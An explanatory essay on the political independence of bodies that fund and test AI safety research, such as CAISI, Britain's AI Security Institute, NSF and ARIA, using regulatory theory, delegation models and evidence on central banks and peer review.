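# Political independence of the bodies that fund and evaluate AI safety research

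## What does political independence mean for a body that funds or tests AI safety?

A body that funds AI safety research or tests AI models is politically independent if it can decide what to fund, test and publish without direction from elected leaders or their appointees. AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence can fail or do harm, and how to prevent this. Governments, charitable donors and AI companies pay for it. A few public and private bodies also test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon.

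No funding or testing body has that freedom in full. A public body gets its money and tasks from a government, which can usually take both away, and a private body depends on whoever pays it. Calling a body independent therefore means little without saying from whom, over which decisions, and to what extent.

### Funding, evaluating and regulating

People who talk about AI oversight tend to run three jobs together: paying for research, testing models, and regulating the companies that build them.

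Safety funders choose which AI safety research to pay for. They include public science agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, and private donors, such as Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker. The frontier developers (the few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) employ their own safety researchers and also pay for some outside work.

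A public evaluator is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or failures. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its work includes voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers and tests of foreign models, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the Prime Minister moved in July 2026 to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.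 In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluates general-purpose models. Private evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, test models by agreement with the developers.

Regulation is different because it rests on legal force. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) defines a regulator as an entity authorised by statute to impose obligations through licences, approvals, inspections and enforcement. CAISI has none of these powers, and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. AISI also lacks them. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, told its members that the institute "is not a regulator" and that its tests serve as early warnings, not as approvals. By contrast, the EU's AI Act backs the EU AI Office's work with powers to demand information and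 impose fines.

Nearly all research on independent public bodies concerns regulators, but political pressure affects evaluators and funders differently. When a minister pressures a regulator, a licence or a fine changes. An evaluator like CAISI can act only through its findings, so a minister who can keep them from being heard removes most of its effect. Pressure on a funder works more slowly and is harder to see, because the result is research that never gets funded.

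One body can do two of these jobs. The AI Security Institute runs a grants programme as well as testing models, so the same ministers oversee both. Its tests were also meant from the start to help with the third job. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's 2023 founding paper, presented a better understanding of the models as a first step that would inform regulation.

### Who decides whether to publish a bad result?

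Suppose a public evaluator finds that a new model can break into a hospital's network with almost no human help. A large domestic company plans to release the model in two weeks and disputes the test. Should the evaluator publish the finding?

Merit selection means choosing staff or research proposals by expert judgement of quality, not by political or personal ties. In science funding, it usually takes the form of peer review, in which other researchers assess each proposal. A body that selects on merit leaves the hospital result to specialists it hired for their skill. They check whether the test measured what it was supposed to measure, whether a second team gets the same answer, and whether the write-up would give attackers usable instructions. If the work holds up, they publish it without those instructions, regardless of the company's share price.

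Statutory delegation is a legislature's grant of defined tasks and powers to a body by law. For example, a statute could require the evaluator to publish every finished assessment within sixty days, except for details that would endanger national security. The staff would then have a legal duty to publish, and a minister who wanted to withhold a result would have to argue that the exception covers it or persuade the legislature to change the law. The strength of this protection depends on the drafting, because "national security" can be interpreted broadly.

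Political control is the power of elected leaders and their appointees to direct, overrule, staff or close a body. A minister with this power decides whether to release a test result. She might hold it back because hospitals need a month to repair their systems, or because the AI company is about to open an office in a marginal constituency. Voters can punish her for acting on a bad reason, but only if they learn that there was a result.

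Real bodies mix the three, and something like the example happened in the United States in June 2026. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, reports from unnamed sources that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect. Security may well have been their only motive. Evaluators also choose to withhold information themselves. According to techUK, AISI planned from early on to publish only selected portions of its results and to keep its methods confidential. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of political interference. Better evidence is who withheld it, on what grounds, and whether anyone outside could challenge the decision.

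### Seven points of control

Control over publication is only one way an outsider can steer a body. Political scientists who study regulators have listed others. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) covers the head's term of office, the procedures for appointment and dismissal, the source of the budget, control over staff, and whether anyone can overturn the agency's decisions. The OECD groups the routes for undue influence into instructions from the executive, relations with industry, staff, and budget. For bodies that fund or test AI safety, the list also needs to include access to models and control over publication. These bodies often have no legal right to the models they study, and their findings aren't binding, so access and publication matter more to them than to an electricity regulator.

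| Point of control | The question it asks |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a statute create the body and set its tasks, or could an executive order alone abolish it? |
| Appointment | Who picks the head and the senior staff, and by what standard? |
| Removal | Who can dismiss them, and only for a stated reason? |
| Money | Who sets the budget, how often, and could they cut it after an unwelcome finding? |
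| Choice of work | Who decides which proposals it funds, or which models and dangers it tests? |
| Access to models | Who can grant, limit or refuse access to the models that its staff or grantees study? |
| Publication | Who can delay, edit or stop a result? |

Congress has not codified CAISI's tasks. Codification would write the body and its duties into statute, so that an executive order alone could not abolish it. The House science committee unanimously passed a bill to do this, H.R. 9363, in June 2026, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported the next month.

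According to the OECD, appointments are most open to political influence when nominees are chosen, a step that is a "black box" in some countries. This happens before the hearings and announcements that make appointment look like the most public of the seven. The OECD suggests using independent search committees. Removal can quickly undo a careful appointment. In April 2026, the White House forced out a new director of CAISI after four days. The director had no for-cause protection (a legal rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty).

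An evaluator can have a large budget without having a secure one. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. The British government promised AISI an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A large budget is valuable because it lets an evaluator hire people whom the companies would otherwise pay far more, but it doesn't protect the evaluator from the politicians who approve the money. The OECD found that annual budgets make it easier to influence a regulator than multi-year budgets do, and that the source of the money matters less than how governments set and release it.

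Control over what a body works on can shift without any change in the law. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier, and that three of its senior staff would now report to them. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. Developers, however, control access to their models. They can limit what private evaluators see or forgo their evaluations altogether, as the Associated Press observed in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026).

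### Independent of ministers, or of companies?

The same Associated Press article calls CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", though it is part of another institute whose head is also CAISI's acting director. TechUK called AISI "an independent evaluator" when it was part of a ministry. Both descriptions make sense if "independent" means separate from the company whose model is being tested, but not if it means free from ministers.

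Political scientists usually measure independence from ministers. Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* defines political independence as the degree to which an agency makes its daily decisions without interference from politicians or regard for their preferences. Under this definition, an agency is less independent if its director drops a test because the minister would dislike the result, even if the minister never gave an order.

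The threat from companies is called capture, which means that a body drifts towards serving the industry it is meant to judge. The economist George Stigler built a theory of regulation around it in 1971. Gilardi and Maggetti look for signs such as frequent moves of staff between agency and industry, frequent contacts, and a budget too small for the job. The regulators they studied were neither systematically captured nor systematically under direct political control, which is evidence against the strong form of Stigler's theory. They also argue that an agency cannot serve both politicians and industry, so one with little independence from politicians should have a lot from the industry.

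This last claim probably does not carry over to AI. Companies can lobby the minister, who then instructs the agency, and the OECD considers this indirect route more problematic than open lobbying of the regulator. According to the Associated Press, critics of the White House's control over CAISI fear that officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry.

A developer's support for an evaluator doesn't show whether the evaluator is strong or just comfortable for the developer. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI argued to administration officials for preserving CAISI's power, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. OpenAI may want good tests, and it may also prefer a technical office it knows to security officials who could hold up a release.

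### Independence on paper and in practice

A body's formal independence is the degree of freedom from direction that the law gives it, while its actual independence is how freely it acts. The two differ often enough that neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

Gilardi and Maggetti compare formal independence with actual independence from politicians at 16 European regulators of finance, telecoms and competition. Agencies with more formal independence had slightly more actual independence, but the relationship was not statistically significant and explained about 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator acted more freely than its statute would suggest, while Sweden's had strong legal protection but much less freedom in practice. The result shows that legal protection can fail and that some bodies manage without much of it. It doesn't show that statutes are useless, because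 the sample is too small to rule out a strong link between formal and actual independence.

Older agencies also tended to act more freely, so age seems to matter. That is a bad sign for AI evaluators, the oldest of which date only from 2023.

A body's place in government shows even less about its independence than its statute does. The OECD notes that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent in practice than a separate one. AISI is a test of this because it now sits close to the Prime Minister, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also serves as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office announced the appointment in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Transformer judges that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does, but an adviser may keep influence by giving up some independence.

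Independence is also separate from power. An agency with broad powers can still take orders on every case, so Hanretty and Koop criticise older indices that counted such powers as independence. In their data on 175 agencies worldwide, exclusive authority over a sector had almost no connection with the other legal indicators of independence. A public evaluator could therefore be quite independent without the power to stop a release.

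Independence is a matter of degree. In the data Gilardi and Maggetti present, the median regulator scored below 0.3 for formal independence in Germany and Austria and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy, on a scale from 0 to 1. There is no good evidence that a higher score leads to better decisions. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, describe the belief that it does as a chain of three steps, any of which could fail: independence on paper leads to independence in practice, which leads to different decisions, which lead to better outcomes.

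### Independent does not mean unaccountable

A body free of ministers' control can still be accountable to others. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. It treats control as broader, because control includes giving orders in advance. A minister who tells an evaluator which model to leave alone is exercising control, whereas a parliamentary committee holds the evaluator to account when it makes the director defend last year's choice of models.

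Several forums can hold such a body to account. Courts can review whether it kept to the law, and auditors can check whether it spent its money properly. Legislatures can question its head, and other scientists can criticize its methods. Publishing the reasons for its decisions helps all of them, but Bovens insists that openness alone is not accountability, because someone must also read the reasons, question the body about them, and be able to impose consequences based on the answers.

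A body can be both highly independent and highly accountable. The OECD's survey of 149 economic regulators in 42 countries, which Van Langen, Prieto and Danitz analyse, treats the two as separate dimensions. Hanretty and Koop found that bodies with heavier duties to report to the legislature also tended to have more formal independence. Their data cannot show why, but one plausible reason is that legislators who free a body from ministers want to hear from it directly.

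A body can also be under political control without being accountable for its work, and CAISI came close to this in 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had no permanent director for a committee to summon and no new public reports for outsiders to criticise, and members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

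## Why would a government give up control of such a body, and why would it keep it?

Control over an evaluator or a funder is useful to a government, so it needs a reason to give any of it up. Economics and political science usually explain this without assuming that politicians are high-minded. A government may gain from limiting its own future choices, from leaving a decision to people who know more than it does, or from preventing the party that replaces it from changing its policies. Each of these also has disadvantages, and when they outweigh the gain, the same theories explain why a government keeps control.

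### Promises a government will want to break

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still end up worse off than if it had followed a fixed rule. One of its examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build houses. Once houses stand there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If the government could have bound itself never to build dams and levees there, the plain would have stayed empty.

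People act today on what they expect the government to do later. Once they have acted, the government no longer has any reason to consider how its choice would have influenced them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Even a good government can face it. Kydland and Prescott point out that their policymaker is neither stupid nor evil, and takes the whole future into account.

Their main application is inflation. They assume that

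u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x),

where u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, x inflation, xᵉ the inflation people expect, and λ a positive constant. The government can push unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expect. But people who understand this temptation expect the extra inflation, so xᵉ catches up with x and unemployment returns to u*. The country gets higher prices and no additional jobs. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. One of their suggestions was a two-year delay before new monetary and fiscal rules took effect.

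Another remedy is to hand the decision to someone with different preferences. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. Inflation stays lower because everybody knows the banker will resist pressure to raise it. But when large shocks hit the economy, a banker focused on prices lets employment swing too much. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

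*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* later showed that, at least in a simple model of the economy, a government can avoid this cost by giving the bank a suitable inflation target and letting it choose freely how to reach it. This works better than appointing an unusually strict banker. A similar division of labour could suit an AI evaluator. Ministers would name the dangers for it to examine, and the staff would design and run the tests.

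A minister who promises that a public evaluator will publish every result faces a problem much like the one in the flood plain. The promise is useful beforehand because a developer that expects publication will spend more on making its model safe. But by the time the minister receives a bad result about an important domestic company, the developer has already spent the money or saved it. Withholding the result then looks better to the minister, and developers can foresee this. A minister who expects to face the same choice many times has some reason to protect her reputation by publishing, though ministers change jobs often.

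Commitment can also matter to the companies. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the hold-up problem, in which governments are tempted to change the rules after companies have made large, irreversible investments, and companies that expect this invest less. A developer that gives an evaluator an unreleased model faces a small version of the same risk, since it cannot take back what the evaluator learns.

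### When it pays to let an expert decide

Politicians also delegate because specialists know more than they do. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), compare a legislature's choice to a company's decision whether to make a part or buy it. Congress writes detailed policy itself unless an agency's knowledge is worth more than the control it would lose by delegating. In their data on more than 250 major postwar US laws, Congress gave agencies less discretion when the president came from the other party.

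In a simple model of the trade-off, a politician must set the conditions under which a developer may release a new AI system, on a scale where higher numbers mean lighter conditions. She doesn't know the right policy, x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Her loss is the square of the distance between the policy adopted and x, so one large mistake increases her loss more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

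Without information, her best choice is the middle, 0. Her expected loss is then the average of x² over the range:

½ ∫₋₁¹ x² dx = 1/3.

An expert knows x exactly but has a bias b, meaning that he prefers conditions lighter by that amount. If he is free to decide, he chooses x + b, and the politician loses b² every time. The politician gains from delegating only if b² is below 1/3, which means a bias below about 0.58. The same limit applies to a bias towards stricter conditions.

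Suppose the expert starts with a bias of 0.2. The politician's loss from his decisions is 0.04, about an eighth of what she would lose by deciding herself without his knowledge. Developers then offer him future jobs and a steady supply of friendly advice, and his bias rises to 0.7. Her loss from his decisions is now 0.49, so she would do better to decide herself, even though he knows as much as before.

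Her third option is to let him decide within limits. A statute could forbid conditions lighter than a certain point on the scale. With a bias of 0.7, the best ceiling is 0.3, which reduces the expected loss to 0.26, less than the loss from her own uninformed choice.

| Expert's bias | Politician decides alone | Expert decides freely | Expert decides under the best legal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
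| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

So unlimited delegation stops being worthwhile at a much lower level of capture than delegation under a well-drafted law does. The ceiling has to match the expert's bias, though, and the model assumes that the politician knows how large that bias is. Real politicians have to guess its size, and companies have no reason to help them.

The model also assumes that the politician wants the right policy. If developers have lobbied her as well, the public may be better off with the captured expert. When she decides alone and leans towards lighter conditions by an amount p, the public loses 1/3 + p², which exceeds the 0.49 it loses under the captured expert once p is above about 0.4. Capture of an evaluator by companies is therefore a poor reason to give its decisions to a minister whom the same companies can lobby.

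### What silence can tell the public

An evaluator that produces only information raises a different problem, because a government can influence what people believe by choosing which results are published.

Suppose 20 of 100 models fail a safety test, and the government publishes half of the passes but none of the failures. The public then sees 40 passes and hears nothing about the other 60 models, 20 of which failed. A model with no published result therefore has a one in three chance of having failed, compared with one in five among all 100 models.

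The failures are hard to spot because the results for 40 safe models also go unpublished. If the government published every pass, a missing result would prove that a model had failed. If it published nothing, the public would learn nothing from a missing result and would be left with its original estimate of one in five. A general halt to publication, like the one that officials reportedly ordered at CAISI in June 2026, has roughly this effect. It also misleads people less than selective publication does, provided that they know about the halt.

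This assumes that the tests make no mistakes, that a model's danger doesn't affect which passes the government publishes, and that the public knows the failure rate, the government's habits, and which models the evaluator has tested. Outsiders usually know little of this. If they wrongly believe that the government also publishes half of the failures, they will put the risk of a model with no published result at one in five instead of one in three. Selective publication also makes the 40 safe models look riskier than they are, so their developers have a reason to support a rule requiring the government to publish every result.

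### A statute can be a leash

Writing a body into law can also help politicians control it. Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policy, according to the quotation in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, part of an archive of graduate students' notes. Legislators cannot watch every decision, so the coalition that passes a law adds procedures and reporting duties that steer the agency towards what the coalition wants, as Moe summarises their theory in *Power and Political Institutions*. For example, a law might require an AI evaluator to hear a developer's objections before it publishes a report. The developer could then delay every unwelcome report without any minister intervening.

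Murray Horn's theory, which Moe also discusses, puts more weight on the next election. Legislators can promise a benefit to their supporters, but they cannot stop a future legislature from taking it away. So they create agencies that have to serve those supporters and are hard for later politicians to redirect. This helps explain why self-interested politicians insulate agencies. They expect to lose power one day, and they prefer an agency nobody controls to one their opponents control.

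Gilardi (2005) compared the formal independence of regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors, and found a pattern consistent with governments delegating both to make their promises credible and to protect their policies from successors. Regulators also seemed to be less independent where more political actors could block a change in the law, because such actors already make policy stable and so reduce the need to delegate. *A Tale of Two Cities* (Lapuente 2006) gives a similarly strategic account of American local government, where some elected leaders gave civil service commissions the power to hire, fire and promote city employees.

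Moe argues that the winners of a political fight impose a public agency on the losers, who can't leave it as they could a private firm. In the United States, the agency can then outlive the coalition that created it, because a small group can block a repeal at many points in the legislative process.

The losers usually get concessions, however. In a 1989 chapter Moe wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", and the extracts in Wikisum's *Moe* explain why. The agency's supporters fear that their opponents will win later, so they bind it with rigid rules that they would not want on technical grounds. The opponents, who have enough votes to demand concessions, ask for ways to delay and appeal the agency's decisions and for appointments that politicians can influence. The president then adds another layer of control. Moe found the results in three American regulators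 of the 1970s, for consumer products, workplace safety and the environment. A bill to codify an AI evaluator would face the same bargaining, so its supporters should read the clauses on appointment and appeal as carefully as the one that creates the body.

A president can avoid the bargaining by creating an agency alone, and Howell and Lewis (2002) show that presidents often do this when Congress refuses to create one. This is quick and lets the president design the agency to suit himself, but the next president can undo it just as quickly. Any evaluator without a statute has the same weakness.

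### Have independent bodies done better?

Central banks provide the most studied test. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3% a year. Spain and New Zealand had the least independent ones and average inflation of about 8%. Independence had no visible connection with growth or unemployment, so low inflation appeared to have no downside.

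*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, covers up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It codes what the law said about matters such as the governor's term and the bank's power over policy. In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but inflation was higher in countries that changed governors more often. For a new kind of body in a fast-changing political setting, the turnover of directors may therefore be a better guide to its independence than its charter.

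None of this proves that independence lowers inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation tend to have both low inflation and independent central banks, so the same interest group could explain both. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), found that independence explained little once they accounted for other differences, such as openness to trade and past inflation. Cukierman and his colleagues themselves saw signs that high inflation also erodes independence. The early correlations were real, but a country that copied Germany's statute without sharing its hostility to inflation could not count on getting the same low inflation.

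Other regulators can't be judged by a single number like the inflation rate. It is uncertain even whether legal independence leads to actual independence. Gilardi and Maggetti could not confirm that it does in their sample of 16 regulators. Hanretty and Koop did find a link in Western Europe, but they used data on the appointment of chief executives as a proxy for freedom from politics, which may miss other kinds of pressure.

 

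It is harder to test whether independence improves the work itself. *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Hanretty and Koop, 2017) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work, a statistically significant difference. This is the most direct evidence that formal independence leads to better decisions, but it comes from comparing countries, and a well-run state may both write stronger statutes and hire better officials.

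The evidence on appointees comes from one government. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), David Lewis used the scores that George W. Bush's budget office gave several hundred federal programmes for their purpose, planning, management and results. Programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored roughly five points out of 100 lower than those under career managers, after Lewis allowed for other differences. The appointees had more education and more varied careers on average, but the career managers had spent longer in their bureaus and posts, and this experience was associated with higher scores.

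Bush's own officials gave the scores, so hostility to his appointees is unlikely to explain them. But presidents may send appointees to the more troubled or contested programmes, and Lewis could only partly correct for that. A score for good management also doesn't measure whether a programme follows the policy that won the election, which presidents want their appointees to ensure.

### The case for keeping control

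Test results don't settle how much danger is acceptable. Suppose a model makes it slightly easier for an amateur to produce a pathogen and also speeds up work on vaccines. Specialists can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk. Voters can remove a minister who gets this wrong, but not the head of an independent body. This worry is old in American politics. McCubbins recalls that the Jeffersonians wanted Congress to write specific statutes because they thought officials with wide latitude would in effect make the law. Supporters of presidential control add a constitutional argument about who may exercise executive power.

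Security strengthens the case for keeping control. An evaluator that finds a model able to break into a certain kind of industrial software may not know that the water companies are halfway through repairing that software, or that an intelligence service is watching a foreign group exploit it. Publishing the finding on the wrong day could do more harm than the model. Somebody needs all of this information and the authority to give orders to every agency involved, and in most countries only the head of government has both. This fits Moe's account of presidents, as Wikisum relays it, in which they want a coherent bureaucracy under central direction because the public expects them to govern the whole.

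Experts can also have interests and blind spots of their own. Moe cites William Niskanen's work on how government bureaus use their control of the agenda to get their way with the politicians who fund them. At an AI evaluator, some staff hope for a job at a frontier developer and others have built their reputations on the claim that a certain danger is serious, so both groups have reasons to shade their judgement. They also come from a small professional community whose members have read the same papers and worry about the same scenarios, so colleagues who check each other's work may all miss the same things. An outsider with the power to insist can sometimes improve the experts' work. The White House has long demanded economic analysis from ordinary executive agencies, and AEI's *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies* complains that independent American regulators have often lagged in it.

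A government that keeps control can also change course more easily. Rogoff's strict central banker does the most damage when shocks are large, and AI produces large ones. If a statute fixes the list of dangers to test, the list could be out of date before the evaluator starts work, and a legislature may take years to amend it.

These arguments justify a good deal of control, but only if the elected leader uses it for the purposes they describe. Bressman, in a 2003 article in the New York University Law Review, argues that American lawyers have focused so much on political accountability that they have neglected the danger of arbitrary decisions. An elected leader can make an arbitrary decision as easily as an official can, and if the leader suppresses a report, voters rarely hear of it.

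### A body that only tests and reports

The argument from electoral responsibility is much weaker when an evaluator can only report, because the minister still decides what to do about the result. Voters can also judge her decision better if they know what the evaluator told her. The argument keeps its force where a report contains a value judgement, for example when the evaluator calls a model "safe" without saying how much risk that word allows.

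The argument from expertise still holds, because an expert who only advises has to be believed. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model used above, an expert with a known bias of 0.2 can credibly tell the politician only whether x lies above or below a certain point, since she would discount anything more precise. Her expected loss is about 0.12, three times what it would be if she let him decide. Once the bias reaches 0.5, she learns nothing from him.

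This result holds only if she can't check what he says. If a second team can repeat a test, no one has to trust the first team, so an evaluator can offset suspicion of its motives by sharing its methods and data with qualified outsiders. AISI plans to keep its methods confidential, perhaps for good security reasons, but doing so gives up part of this advantage.

Experts' own interests matter most when they choose what to examine or fund, because outsiders have the least to check there. Readers of an honest report on one danger can't learn from it about another that nobody thought to examine. The problem is worse with a safety funder, because nobody can replicate a project that never received money. Elected leaders have a fair claim to set broad priorities, and reviewers' own biases are one reason to let them. The case for leaving decisions to specialists is much stronger for individual proposals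 and test results, since a minister rarely knows more about these than they do.

Ministers have a sound reason to delay publication when security is at risk, but a delay is enough in most of the cases they cite. Once the water companies have repaired their software, there is little reason to withhold the finding. A law could let a minister withhold a result for a fixed period and require her to justify any extension to a legislative committee in private. She could still prevent harm, but it would be harder for her to suppress a result just because it embarrassed a company or her own government.

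## How does merit selection of research work, and how well does it choose?

Merit selection of research assumes that other researchers can tell which proposals are worth funding. Most of the evidence comes from medical research, and it suggests that reviewers are fairly good at rejecting weak proposals but poor at ranking the good ones. Public funders have built quite different systems around reviewers' judgments, varying mainly in how much they leave to the reviewers and how much to a single expert on the funder's staff.

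### From call to grant at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the basic research at American universities. A presidential order of August 2025 gave political appointees a part in its selection process. The process NSF designed before then starts with a call for proposals at least 90 days before the deadline. A programme officer, usually a scientist or engineer, checks that each proposal follows the rules and then normally finds at least three outside experts to review it. They may write separate reviews, meet as a panel, or do both. The officer must also identify reviewers with conflicts of interest. All reviewers apply the same two criteria, intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning what the project could do for society.

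The reviewers only advise. The programme officer reads their reviews, then considers things that someone judging a single proposal can't see, such as whether NSF already funds similar work or whether a promising new area needs more people. A proposal can therefore be funded without top marks from every reviewer, and according to NSF even a full set of "excellent" scores doesn't guarantee a grant. The officer recommends an award or a rejection to the division director, who normally makes the final decision on the science. A grants officer then checks the finances, and only this officer can commit money.

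Rejected applicants get an explanation and the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed, and can ask NSF to reconsider. An official who wanted to favour a friend would have to persuade several people and leave a written record, most of which the applicant could request. This safeguard is incomplete because NSF staff judge some urgent and exploratory proposals without outside review.

The National Science Board sits above the staff. Its part-time members set NSF's policies and approved the two criteria, but they look at few individual grants. In the early 1990s, according to the National Academies, the board had to approve awards of at least $6 million over five years or $1.5 million a year, and any that raised new policy questions.

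### Truman's objection

The design goes back to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed American wartime research. *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the President, proposed a national research foundation governed by about nine members who held no other government post. The President would choose them for their interest in the work and their ability to promote it, and they would choose the director. Bush wanted the foundation to have stable funds over several years and to leave universities in control of their own research, while remaining responsible to the President and Congress.

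In 1947 Congress passed a similar bill, for a body with 24 part-time members, and President Harry Truman vetoed it. He objected that it would hand public money and important national policies to people who were essentially private citizens, and that he could not hold responsible a director he had not appointed. He also argued that because most of the members would work for institutions that could apply for grants, they would be suspected of favouritism however honest they were.

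The National Science Foundation Act of 1950, a compromise, let the President appoint the director for six years, with the Senate's consent, and dismiss him earlier. The President also appointed the board's 24 members for six-year terms, but had to choose people distinguished in their fields. The Act said little about how to judge individual proposals, so peer review developed mainly as NSF's own practice. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, describes merit review as a bargain on which NSF's legitimacy has rested ever since. Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, also thinks Congress weakened the board in 2012 by ending Senate confirmation of its members. The White House dismissed the entire board in April 2026.

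The 1950 Act met Truman's first objection, which was about control. His second objection, that a community would be giving money to itself, remains no matter who appoints the director.

### The Haldane principle, and an agency built to depart from it

British law protects peer review through the Haldane principle, which holds that ministers should leave decisions on individual research projects to researchers. The principle is named after Lord Haldane, who wrote a 1918 report on the machinery of government, but the historian David Edgerton has argued that politicians invented it in the 1960s and claimed it was older. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), defines it to mean that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review.

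The Act requires ministers to "have regard to" the principle when they fund or direct UKRI. A minister must therefore consider it but could, with reasons, give something else more weight. The definition also covers only individual proposals, so a minister can still ask for more research on AI and less on something else.

The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) announced a second kind of funder to complement UKRI. ARIA hires experts as programme directors for a few years and gives each wide discretion. Ilan Gur, its first chief executive, told PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed* that ARIA first asked candidates what they would do with £50 million to change the country's future. A director picks a field and publishes a thesis about what research could achieve there. ARIA's leaders, advised by outside reviewers, must approve the programme.

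ARIA (2024) describes how it then chooses projects. Applicants send a concept paper of no more than three pages, and the director encourages some of them to write a full proposal. At least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, score each full proposal. They cannot pass or fail it, and ARIA doesn't simply average their scores. It prefers proposals that are outstanding in some respects to ones that are decent in all. The director puts together a portfolio, defends it at an internal meeting and must get the chief executive's approval. If the director has a conflict of interest, another director handles the proposal.

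NSF's reviewers only advise, as ARIA's do. But an NSF programme officer usually works within a field that other people have defined, while an ARIA director defines the field, runs the competition and picks the winners. ARIA's approach makes it easier to fund an idea that most specialists think is odd, but it also means that one person's mistake can affect a whole programme.

ARIA has its own Act of Parliament and a board, and says it has a high degree of independence in distributing its funds. In *ARIA has appointed its programme directors*, Coe welcomed the model as one that "explicitly rejects short-term accountability" and has legal backing for a decade. Parliamentary committees can question ARIA, but Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, which makes it harder for anyone else to check how a director chose what to fund.

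### What these systems funded in AI safety

NSF's main programme for AI safety research, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had proposal deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF ran it jointly with two private donors, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, a foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to research projects. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, and ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. The projects included work on algorithms that take safety into account as they learn.

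The programme's stated goal was to make systems robust to extreme events and to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. Donors who help pay for a call like this can shape the research by influencing its subject, even if they never see a proposal. This influence is mild, and here it probably added safety research that NSF would not otherwise have paid for. The programme also depended on three organisations wanting the same thing at the same time. NSF has since archived the programme, whose last deadline was in January 2024.

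ARIA made a larger and more concentrated bet. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, a software engineer. He wanted to show that a "gatekeeper" could let powerful AI systems act only when mathematical proofs showed that the risk was acceptably low. ARIA lists 22 theory projects under the programme, and the titles of at least nine refer to category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, or to its tools. Several project leaders were independent researchers or worked for small organisations. A panel that scored each project separately would probably not have chosen this collection.

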